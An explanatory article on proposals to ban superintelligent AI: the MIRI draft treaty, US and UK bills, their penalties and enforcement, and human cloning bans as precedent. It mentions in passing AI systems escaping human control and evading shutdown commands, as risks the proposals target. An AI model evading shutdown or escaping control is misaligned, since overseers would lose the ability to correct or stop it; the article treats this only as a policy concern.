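# A permanent global moratorium on AI above a capability threshold

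## What a permanent moratorium on advanced AI means

A permanent global moratorium on advanced AI would be a worldwide commitment never to build artificial intelligence above a set level of ability. People could still develop and use AI below that level. Supporters argue that machines far more capable than humans would probably escape human control, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. They also argue that the commitment could hold, because the world has so far refrained from cloning humans and has outlawed biological weapons. Critics doubt that rival states and companies would keep the commitment, and some think the world would give up too much by making it.

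### Compute, training and superintelligence

Most AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Researchers call the computing power this takes "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

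In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 100-million-fold in ten years. He wanted to limit both the total computation that goes into a network, measured in FLOP, and the speed at which the finished network may run, measured in FLOP per second. The speed limit was meant to let humans keep up with the network.

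A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so the models that count as frontier change over time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. A permanent moratorium therefore needs a fixed threshold. The one most often discussed in 2026 is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Writers set the capability threshold at different levels. In the published description of the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), it is a system that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task. Aguirre's "highly superhuman" AI would surpass whole institutions, for instance by doing theoretical physics better than the entire community of physicists. He thinks expert-level AI is close to this second threshold, because many copies of an expert-level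 system, running fast and sharing what they learn, would probably reach it. He avoids the word "superintelligence" because it suggests a sharp boundary that he doubts exists.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong* that AI systems in the summer of 2026 were doing a large share of the programming at the companies that build them. He placed them at the lower edge of the human range on many tasks. Developers have released stronger models since, so his description, if anything, understates current abilities, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence in either of the senses above.

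### Pause, moratorium, conditional prohibition, permanent ban

People who want to stop AI development often use these words interchangeably, which obscures a real difference over what happens when nobody does anything.

| Commitment | What ends it | If nobody acts | What a would-be builder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A set date | Development resumes | Wait |
| Moratorium | A decision to lift it | The halt continues | Persuade those who decide |
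| Conditional prohibition | A finding that the stated conditions hold | The prohibition continues | Show that the conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | Nothing in its own terms | The ban continues | Get the ban itself repealed |

A permanent ban can still end, because parliaments can repeal laws and states can leave treaties. It differs from a moratorium in that its text includes no procedure for ending it. A moratorium can also last forever if nobody lifts it, and in that sense the phrase "permanent moratorium" is coherent. Its supporters hope it will be permanent, but each generation would have to choose to keep it.

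Ord argues for a moratorium rather than a pause because a moratorium puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. A pause, he told 80,000 Hours, suggests that people still want superintelligence, only later, and when it ends, development resumes without anyone having to justify it. He compared a moratorium to a parent's decision that the family is not going skydiving. The decision has no expiry date, but a child who later brings good evidence that skydiving is safe may change the parent's mind.

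Ord gave two reasons for placing the burden there. The first is the size of the stakes. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and he sees nothing like a wartime effort to reduce the risk. (This figure leaves out any lives that superintelligence might save, so it shows that the stakes are enormous but not whether the expected harms outweigh the benefits.) The second is legitimacy. Most people on Earth have never considered whether they want superintelligence, and Ord thinks at least half of the world's people should favour it before anyone builds it.

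In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, thought in hindsight that such a halt would have achieved almost nothing, because chips would have kept improving and the models of the day were too weak either to pose a direct danger or to help much with safety research. On this view, the time available for a halt is limited and should be saved for when it would help most. Ord, who signed the letter, dislikes that framing. He took "at least" to mean that the halt would continue until humanity was putting in an effort that matched the stakes, though he concedes that the wording was ambiguous. Wiblin's objection applies to a six-month pause. It is weaker against a halt without an end date, which has no fixed number of months to use up, unless stopping too early would provoke a backlash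 that made a later halt impossible.

According to Wiblin, people at the AI companies immediately want to know what they would have to accomplish during a halt to get it lifted. A conditional prohibition lists these requirements, and some proposals from 2025 and 2026 take this form. Ord would offer only a rough list. He likes a standard that he credits to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, under which developers would have to meet the ordinary level of evidence that society demands from anyone who imposes large risks on strangers. But he suspects that nobody yet knows the full set of conditions. If a list drawn up now omitted something important, a company could satisfy every item and still build something disastrous. If the list is left open, however, a moratorium may look to the companies much like a permanent ban. Ord's own proposal fits more than one category, since he would accept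 a halt that lasts either until developers meet some standard or for the foreseeable future.

### From relinquishment to a worldwide halt

The idea is older than the AI systems its supporters now want it to cover. In an April 2000 essay in Wired, Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned of the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He expected human-level computing power in about thirty years. He mainly feared self-replication, because a single accident with an engineered germ, microscopic machine or robot that can copy itself could become a global catastrophe. He concluded that technological shields against these threats would be about as dangerous as the threats themselves. He thought the only realistic course left was "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

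Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions, which he called a "shining example". As he told it, the country acted out of self-interest. The weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so a country that pioneered them would be arming its future enemies. He contrasted this with the failure to control nuclear weapons. After 1945, American officials and scientists proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The resulting Baruch Plan went to the United Nations in 1946, but states never adopted it, and within ten years both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

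Joy acknowledged that his new cases would be hard. He argued that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, and companies were developing these technologies for ordinary markets. Relinquishment would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. It would also need scientists to bind themselves by something like the Hippocratic oath and be willing to blow the whistle. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. People still disagree about whether to relinquish such technologies or oversee their development.

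For two decades, the proposed moratorium would have had little to prohibit. Ord recalls wondering, around 2011, whether there should be a moratorium on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one still, and so on. But it was hard to interest anyone in giving up something that no one could do.

GPT-4 and the open letter of March 2023 changed that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. He wrote in TIME that month that a moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every specialised AI chip sold and to cap the compute used in any training run, lowering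 the cap over the years as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. He also wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

He thought six months was too short to matter. The first attempt at superhuman AI has to go right, he argued, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it, and the necessary science could easily take thirty years. Yet he allowed that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given enough preparation and new scientific insight. By the definitions above, he was asking for a very long moratorium, which is less than a permanent ban. He did not expect governments to agree to the moratorium.

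Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had published the open letter, first circulated his paper later in 2023. On whether to build AI that outperforms humans in general he wrote: "Not now, perhaps not ever." His case runs in six steps:

1. AI that rivals experts, and then surpasses them, may be only a few years away.
2. Such systems carry profound risks, from severe social disruption up to human extinction.
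3. Weaker systems can deliver nearly all of the benefits that people want.
4. Many of the benefits said to require superhuman AI are themselves dangerous technologies, and humanity can wait for the rest.
5. The weaker systems will be disruptive too, but good governance could manage them.
6. Stopping is feasible.

The sixth step depends on hardware, and here Aguirre disagrees with Joy. Joy had worried that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them. Aguirre replied, in effect, that the AI developed since then does depend on something like uranium, because it needs huge amounts of computation on chips that only a handful of firms can make. A cap on computation would therefore restrict it. He granted that the cap would not be enough forever, since someone might eventually reach the same ability by another method or by connecting many smaller networks.

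### The argument from precedent

Aguirre also listed technologies that humanity had chosen not to develop or had stopped advancing, among them human cloning, germline engineering (changes to human genes that later generations inherit), eugenics and advanced biological weapons. Joy had used one such case and Ord uses others. Set out step by step, the reasoning they share is this:

1. Humanity has forgone technologies that it was able to develop.
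2. The means that held those technologies back could also hold back AI above some threshold.
3. Therefore a lasting ban on such AI is possible.

The conclusion is only about whether a ban is feasible, which is a separate question from whether a ban is a good idea.

Human cloning and germline engineering mainly support the first premise, by countering Kurzweil's view that people will build whatever they can. One clear exception is enough to refute that view. Ord uses the example of eugenics. He says that between about 1880 and 1920, intellectuals of all kinds assumed that everyone would alter the makeup of future generations once science made it possible. Science did make it possible, but the the expected programme did not follow.

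Ord's explanation of these two cases also bears on the second premise. He argues that researchers came to think the work was wrong and stopped wanting to do it; no inspectors check the world's laboratories for clones. If he is right, the means in question is a norm, a shared expectation that restrains people even where nobody inspects them. AI researchers could in principle acquire one. Ord prefers this route because he thinks it would be very hard to counter the commercial rewards of ever stronger AI with penalties and incentives. His explanation needs testing against the history, though. People may refrain from cloning because they find it repugnant, or because hardly anyone stood to gain much from a clone, and only the first reason would carry over to a technology that promises great wealth.

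The ban on biological weapons is closer than the cloning case to what the United States and China would have to do, because rival states agreed to give up a military capability. It is evidence that governments sometimes give up something that might bring them power, which is the part of the first premise that cloning supports least. For the second premise, it offers another means, a treaty based on each party's interest in keeping a cheap and easily copied weapon out of everyone's hands. How well the treaty worked is disputed, since the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

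A sceptic can grant the first premise and still defend a narrower rule, that states and companies do not forgo technologies that promise both large profits and military advantage. Neither precedent obviously refutes this rule, because cloned children had no mass market and generals had other weapons. Joy's example of failed relinquishment is nuclear weapons, which did promise a decisive advantage. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, and that premise depends on whether the restraint came from methods people can use again or from the modest appeal of what they gave up.

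## What the written proposals would forbid

Campaigners and legislators drafted proposals to halt superintelligence between October 2025 and September 2026. The shortest is a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute, quoted in full in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. (The statement dates from October 2025, though the institute's page about it is dated March 2026.) The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The longest is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation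 of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Two bills followed in September 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel took up the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The British draft also contains ControlAI's terms for a worldwide treaty, which it would require the government to seek.

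### Whom the texts would bind

The statement is not binding. It includes no penalties or supervising body, and it does not say who should enact the prohibition. That probably helped it attract signatories who agree on little else, such as the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The two bills would bind people and companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, proposes that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. ControlAI's draft would also bind the Crown, so a British government could not exempt its own laboratories or armed forces. But a company working wholly outside the United Kingdom would commit no offence under the draft, and most frontier development happens in the United States and China.

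National bans are weak on their own, even in a leading AI country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Both bills therefore direct their governments to work for a worldwide ban.

Under Article I of MIRI's proposed treaty, each state would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop states outside the treaty. The third promise goes further than the corresponding article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers undertake not to pass on their weapons or help others to acquire them. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by arguing that the nuclear treaty could survive a few new nuclear states, whereas a single superintelligence anywhere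 would defeat the purpose of theirs. The parties would also stop recognizing the right of states outside the treaty to own large clusters of AI chips or the equipment to make them.

### Which acts would become illegal

All the legal texts restrict the work that leads up to a superintelligence as well as the finished system. Nobody knows exactly how much more progress it would take to produce one, so a law that forbade only the finished system might take effect too late.

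MIRI's proposed treaty would limit both training and research. Parties would ban training runs above a compute threshold and supervise smaller ones down to a second threshold. The treaty would presume that anyone who trains a system in breach of these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so no one would have to prove the developer's purpose. People could keep using existing models but not retrain them on a large scale.

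The research limits, which are more unusual, cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A technical body would classify such research as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which parties could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative because better training methods would gradually make the compute limit ineffective. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

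ControlAI approaches the same problem through criminal law. Its draft defines four "precursor skills": the abilities to break into computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technologies such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve a system in any of these skills would count as work designed to facilitate superintelligence, which would be an offence. Proceeding with reckless disregard of the risk would also be an offence. If a developer's work had materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. A developer charged with an intentional offence could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety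 code as a defence.

A separate offence in ControlAI's draft bill covers automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing better AI systems without a person approving each stage. According to the sponsors' press release for the Sanders-Casar bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true, ControlAI's draft would require British laboratories to give up some current methods, even though its title mentions only superintelligence.

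The American bill would ban superintelligence and halt other "advanced" AI until a regulator is ready. The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar stressed at a press call on the day of introduction that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement and prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

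### Who would be in charge

Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Instead of creating a new agency, ControlAI's draft gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement to an existing public authority.

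The Home Secretary could order a company to suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that it was breaking the law and adding to the risk. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction to a company that had broken no rule, if one of a system's precursor skills was approaching a dangerous level. The direction would last up to six months and could be renewed, but only after a fresh review and a statement of reasons to Parliament each time.

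MIRI's treaty would create an Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China. Each member would have a veto. The council would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the director of a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the system from day to day. In an emergency, the director could immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

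Other countries would have little say. They could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would bind nearly two hundred states as soon as the council's two members agreed on it. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where the power over AI lies and that a small council can act quickly. They leave room for more members, and expect the other permanent members of the UN Security Council to join only if the treaty served their interests.

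The council decides by consensus whether a party has broken the treaty. On a plain reading, the United States or China, the two countries best placed to build a superintelligence, could veto a finding against itself.

### Penalties

The American bill would imprison individuals for up to 20 years, a penalty its sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

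Under ControlAI's draft, an individual could be imprisoned for life for developing or operating a superintelligence, or for automating AI research. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus a daily fine if it carried on. The court would also have to confiscate the models, code and hardware involved, and normally have them destroyed. A firm that expected superintelligence to bring it enormous wealth might accept the fine, but the prison terms and confiscation would probably deter it more. Concealing information from the authorities or obstructing an inspector could bring two years in prison. The draft also includes leniency for people who report their own accidental breaches and protection for whistleblowers.

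MIRI's treaty leaves punishment of individuals to each state but requires penalties to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest parties might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

If a state broke the treaty, the council could demand closer monitoring, require the state to surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows what it calls Protective Actions, such as sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Article XII would thus give states a limited legal power to carry out the kind of airstrikes on rogue data centres that Yudkowsky called for. A state would need credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. It would have to try sanctions and diplomacy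 first unless time was short, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the action to seize territory or change a government.

Any party could take Protective Action without asking the council first, which partly fills the gap left by the veto. If China blocked a finding against itself, the United States could still act on its own evidence, and vice versa. But the final sanction would then be an attack by one nuclear power on another. Parties would promise in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. A government whose data centres had been attacked might not feel bound by that promise, and a state outside the treaty would not have made it.

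### Which halts could end

| Text | What would end the halt | Kind of halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | A decision to lift it, once scientists agree on safety and the public strongly supports it | Conditional prohibition |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Agreement between the council's members, for which the authors suggest conditions | Conditional in purpose, a moratorium in its articles |
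| Sanders–Casar bill: superintelligence | Repeal by Congress | Permanent ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill: other advanced AI | A working regulator with rules and a review process | Conditional prohibition, which the sponsors call a pause |
| Sobel's UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | Repeal by Parliament | Permanent ban |
| ControlAI's treaty terms | Left to negotiators | Undecided |

The statement's signatories want the prohibition kept at least until both conditions are met, which leaves governments free to keep it afterwards. The statement includes no test for either condition. Measured public support depends heavily on the question asked. In the institute's own American poll, 64 per cent favoured waiting for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent favoured the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, presented the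 result as 95 per cent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, but some of them may want development regulated rather than stopped.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for the safety measures that any dangerous technology ought to have. This description fits the first condition well. A drug company may not sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe, and few people would call that a moratorium. The second condition is different because the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. A safety standard that nobody knows how to meet also works as a ban until someone finds a way to meet it.

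Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest what this might require:

- a research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend)
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
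- a single, globally monitored project to do the building

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, though these conditions appear only in the paper that accompanies the treaty. The treaty's article on duration makes the agreement unlimited, and its article on revision lets the council amend it by consensus, but neither sets conditions for ending the halt. Leaving the conditions out avoids the danger that Ord saw in an incomplete list, since no company could claim a right to proceed under MIRI's articles. However, the American and Chinese governments could end the halt for any reason they agreed on. They could also loosen it without amending the treaty, by approving higher compute limits or exemptions for activities that the technical body considered safe.

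The American bill's upper tier is a permanent ban, in that the sponsors' summaries contain no condition for lifting it. The lower tier, a halt on advanced AI, is harder to classify. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the halt as temporary, but the summaries give it no end date. It would last until the new department had rules and a review process in place. If the department never finished its rules, the halt would continue indefinitely, and an administration that disliked the halt could end it early by adopting weak rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* in the Los Angeles Times.

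ControlAI's draft has no expiry date and no conditions for lifting the ban. The Home Secretary could add to the list of precursor skills, but only Parliament could remove the four that the draft names.

These differences would matter if a treaty and a national law were both in force. Suppose the United States had joined MIRI's treaty and passed the Sanders–Casar bill, and the council later decided that superintelligence had become safe to build. American companies still could not build it until Congress repealed its own ban.

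### How a state could leave

Treaties usually allow parties to withdraw, whereas people bound by a national law can escape it only by moving abroad. MIRI's draft treaty borrows its withdrawal clause from arms control, allowing a party to leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give twelve months' notice, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

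During those twelve months, the departing state must, under supervision, either hand control of its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to the council or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this process has no ready precedent. After leaving, the state can still face Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence.

This would constrain a small country, but it is hard to see who would enforce it against the United States or China, whose own governments make up the council. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. They mention stronger measures that parties could adopt, though the draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that shut them down for good. Chips could need regular permission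 from several countries to keep running. Important data centres could also be placed in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

ControlAI's treaty terms are much less detailed. Section 32 of its draft bill calls for all parties to ban superintelligence and for limits on its precursors. The treaty should also have inspection and enforcement arrangements good enough to give reasonable assurance, a way for more states to join, and measures to induce them to do so. The terms do not cover duration, voting or withdrawal. They are instructions to British negotiators. To keep negotiations moving, the draft would also require the government to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of every year and report annually to Parliament, setting out its negotiating aims in the first report.

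### The two bills in Parliament and Congress

The American bill's sponsors announced its introduction on 23 September 2026, the date of Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk gave the date of introduction as 3 September, but on that day Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the legislation as "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. Sanders had introduced a separate bill in March that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The Associated Press considered the September bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where even milder rules had struggled.

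The British bill was due to be presented on 8 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, which an individual MP brings forward without the government. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 8 September that the government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures on risks to national security.

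## How human cloning has been held back

As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, although scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996. Aguirre and Ord both count this as a case of people declining a technology within their reach. How well it supports their view depends on how close anyone has come to being able to clone a human, and on why those who might have tried did not.

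### How cloning works

The standard method is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or a sperm, and its nucleus contains nearly all of the animal's genes. The procedure that produced Dolly the sheep, which Oxford University Press' *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning* describes, went broadly like this:

1. Researchers took a somatic cell from the animal they wanted to copy, in this case from the udder of an adult ewe.
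2. They took an egg from another sheep, at the stage when a sperm would normally fertilise it, and removed its nucleus.
3. They put the cell and the emptied egg together and passed electric pulses through them. The pulses fused the two and started the egg developing as if a sperm had entered it.
4. They let the embryo grow for several days into a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. The outer layer of a blastocyst forms the placenta, and a clump inside it, the inner cell mass, forms the fetus.
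5. They transferred the embryo to the womb of a surrogate mother.

Reproductive cloning goes through all five steps to produce a baby, while therapeutic cloning stops after the fourth. Researchers then extract stem cells from the inner cell mass, which destroys the embryo. These cells can grow into any tissue and would genetically match the patient who supplied the somatic cell. A team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so scientists have completed the first four steps with human cells. The fifth is routine in fertility clinics.

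A human clone would be the donor's identical twin, born years later, with none of the donor's memories.

Animal cloning predates Dolly the sheep. According to *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, a review of the field, researchers made the first cloned embryos, of the northern leopard frog, in 1952 and the first complete cloned animals, also frogs, in 1957.

### How often it fails

Dolly's makers produced 277 embryos. Only 29 developed far enough to transfer, and these led to one live birth, or 0.4 per cent of the embryos made. The figures come from the National Academies' *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects*, which cover experiments up to August 2001. Many of the animals in these tables died soon after birth. In one experiment, 7 of 14 cloned lambs died within thirty hours and 4 more within twelve weeks. Cloned calves were often oversized,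 and some had failing lungs, defective hearts or malformed joints. Surrogates were also at risk. In one cattle experiment, four of the five lost fetuses that researchers described came from cows that had died late in pregnancy.

Monkeys were even harder to clone. In January 2018, a Chinese team announced the first two macaques cloned by Dolly's method, both from the cells of a fetus. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reported that the researchers put 79 embryos into 21 surrogates, which led to six pregnancies and two live births. The team also tried adult cells, which anyone who wanted a clone of themselves would have to use. According to GeekWire, the team transferred 260 embryos in all, so about 181 must have come from adult cells. Those led to two births, and both infants died within hours.

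Results improved slightly after that. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reported five clones of a monkey that was already born. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to clone the rhesus macaque, a different species, and at first had almost no success, as described in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer*.

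| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells (Axios, 2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, gene-edited donor (Liu and colleagues, 2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaque, standard method (Liao and colleagues, 2024) | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaque, replaced placenta (Liao and colleagues, 2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

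Cloning fails so often largely because eggs are often bad at resetting the chemical marks on a somatic cell's DNA that switch genes on and off. The egg has to clear the marks of a skin cell, for example, and restore those of an early embryo. Liao and colleagues found that cloned blastocysts, unlike those from ordinary fertilisation, had lost marks that normally silence one parent's copy of certain genes. The placentas of cloned fetuses were overgrown and calcified. Among the monkey pregnancies that failed, half of the cloned fetuses had died by about day 60, compared with about day 130 for non-cloned fetuses.

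As a remedy, the researchers gave the clone a normal placenta. They took the inner cell mass out of a cloned embryo and injected it into a fertilised embryo whose own inner cell mass they had removed. One rhesus macaque born this way was still healthy after two years. But they had started with 113 cloned embryos, and one survivor is too few to establish a reliable success rate. In humans, each attempt would also use up a fertilised embryo.

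Nobody knows what the rates would be for people. The results might be better than in monkeys, because human embryologists have far more practice. But if they matched the 2018 results with fetal cells, a clinic would need about ten surrogate mothers for each baby, and most of the pregnancies would end in loss. No ethics committee would approve a trial of a fertility treatment on those terms.

### The first bans

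The paper that announced Dolly, *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, appeared in Nature on 27 February 1997. Five days later President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. He also asked privately funded scientists to refrain while a national commission on bioethics studied the question for ninety days. The commission advised Congress to prohibit reproductive cloning, but with an expiry date so that legislators would have to reconsider it.

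International bodies soon followed, without setting an expiry date. In November 1997, UNESCO declared in Article 11 of its non-binding Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights that reproductive cloning is contrary to human dignity and should not be permitted. The Council of Europe went further in January 1998 with a protocol that forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol is binding, but only on states that ratify it. Britain and Germany never joined its parent convention. Britain objected to the convention's ban on creating embryos for research, while many Germans thought it protected embryos too weakly.

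American scientists opposed human cloning mainly on safety grounds. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in the National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) that nobody should yet try to clone a child, because the attempt would be "dangerous and likely to fail". The panel wanted a legal ban with substantial penalties until researchers had proved cloning safe and society was willing to accept it, according to HealthDay's *Scientists Urge U.S. to Ban Human Cloning* (2002). The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence sets much the same two conditions for lifting the prohibition it calls for.

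The reasons for a ban affect how long it is likely to last. Better technique could remove the objection that cloning injures children and their mothers, but not the objection that copying a person is wrong in itself.

Some people rejected both objections. Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced in 1998 that he would open a cloning clinic. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos said in 2001 that they would clone children for infertile couples. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, claimed that a cloned girl had been born. Clonaid never produced a child for independent genetic testing, and Seed, Antinori and Zavos never showed that they had succeeded.

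### How the UN treaty failed

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. Governments already agreed that states should ban reproductive cloning, but they could not agree about therapeutic cloning. Even in 2005, after the negotiations had failed, Singapore's delegate said that states were still unanimous in supporting a ban on reproductive cloning, according to the UN press release on the final vote.

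By autumn 2003 countries had split into two camps, and the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* page lists the proposals of both. Costa Rica had drafted a treaty to ban every form of human cloning, and 45 states, including the United States, Italy and Spain, sponsored a resolution with the same aim. Fourteen others, among them Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a rival resolution for a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning but let each country decide about cloning for research.

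A compromise was hard to find because each camp thought the other's treaty worse than none. States that regarded an embryo as a human life could not accept a treaty that allowed laboratories to create embryos and then required their destruction. Nigeria's delegate called it an "inconceivable paradox" to sacrifice one life to serve another. Supporters of the total ban also argued that once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, nobody could reliably prevent a doctor from transferring one to a womb. The other camp would not sign a treaty that outlawed therapeutic cloning, because it hoped the research would lead to treatments for serious diseases and some of its members already allowed it.

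On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed to put off the debate until 2005. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Britain, China, France, Germany, India and Japan voted for the delay. The United States and Costa Rica, which had hoped to win a vote on the total ban, opposed the delay. A month later the General Assembly shortened it to one year, but the camps still disagreed when the debate resumed. In November 2004 the Assembly's legal committee gave up on a treaty and began work on a non-binding declaration.

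The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent. Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The text calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government could read this as condemning all cloning or only the kinds it already considered contrary to human dignity. South Africa's delegate thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous and abstained.

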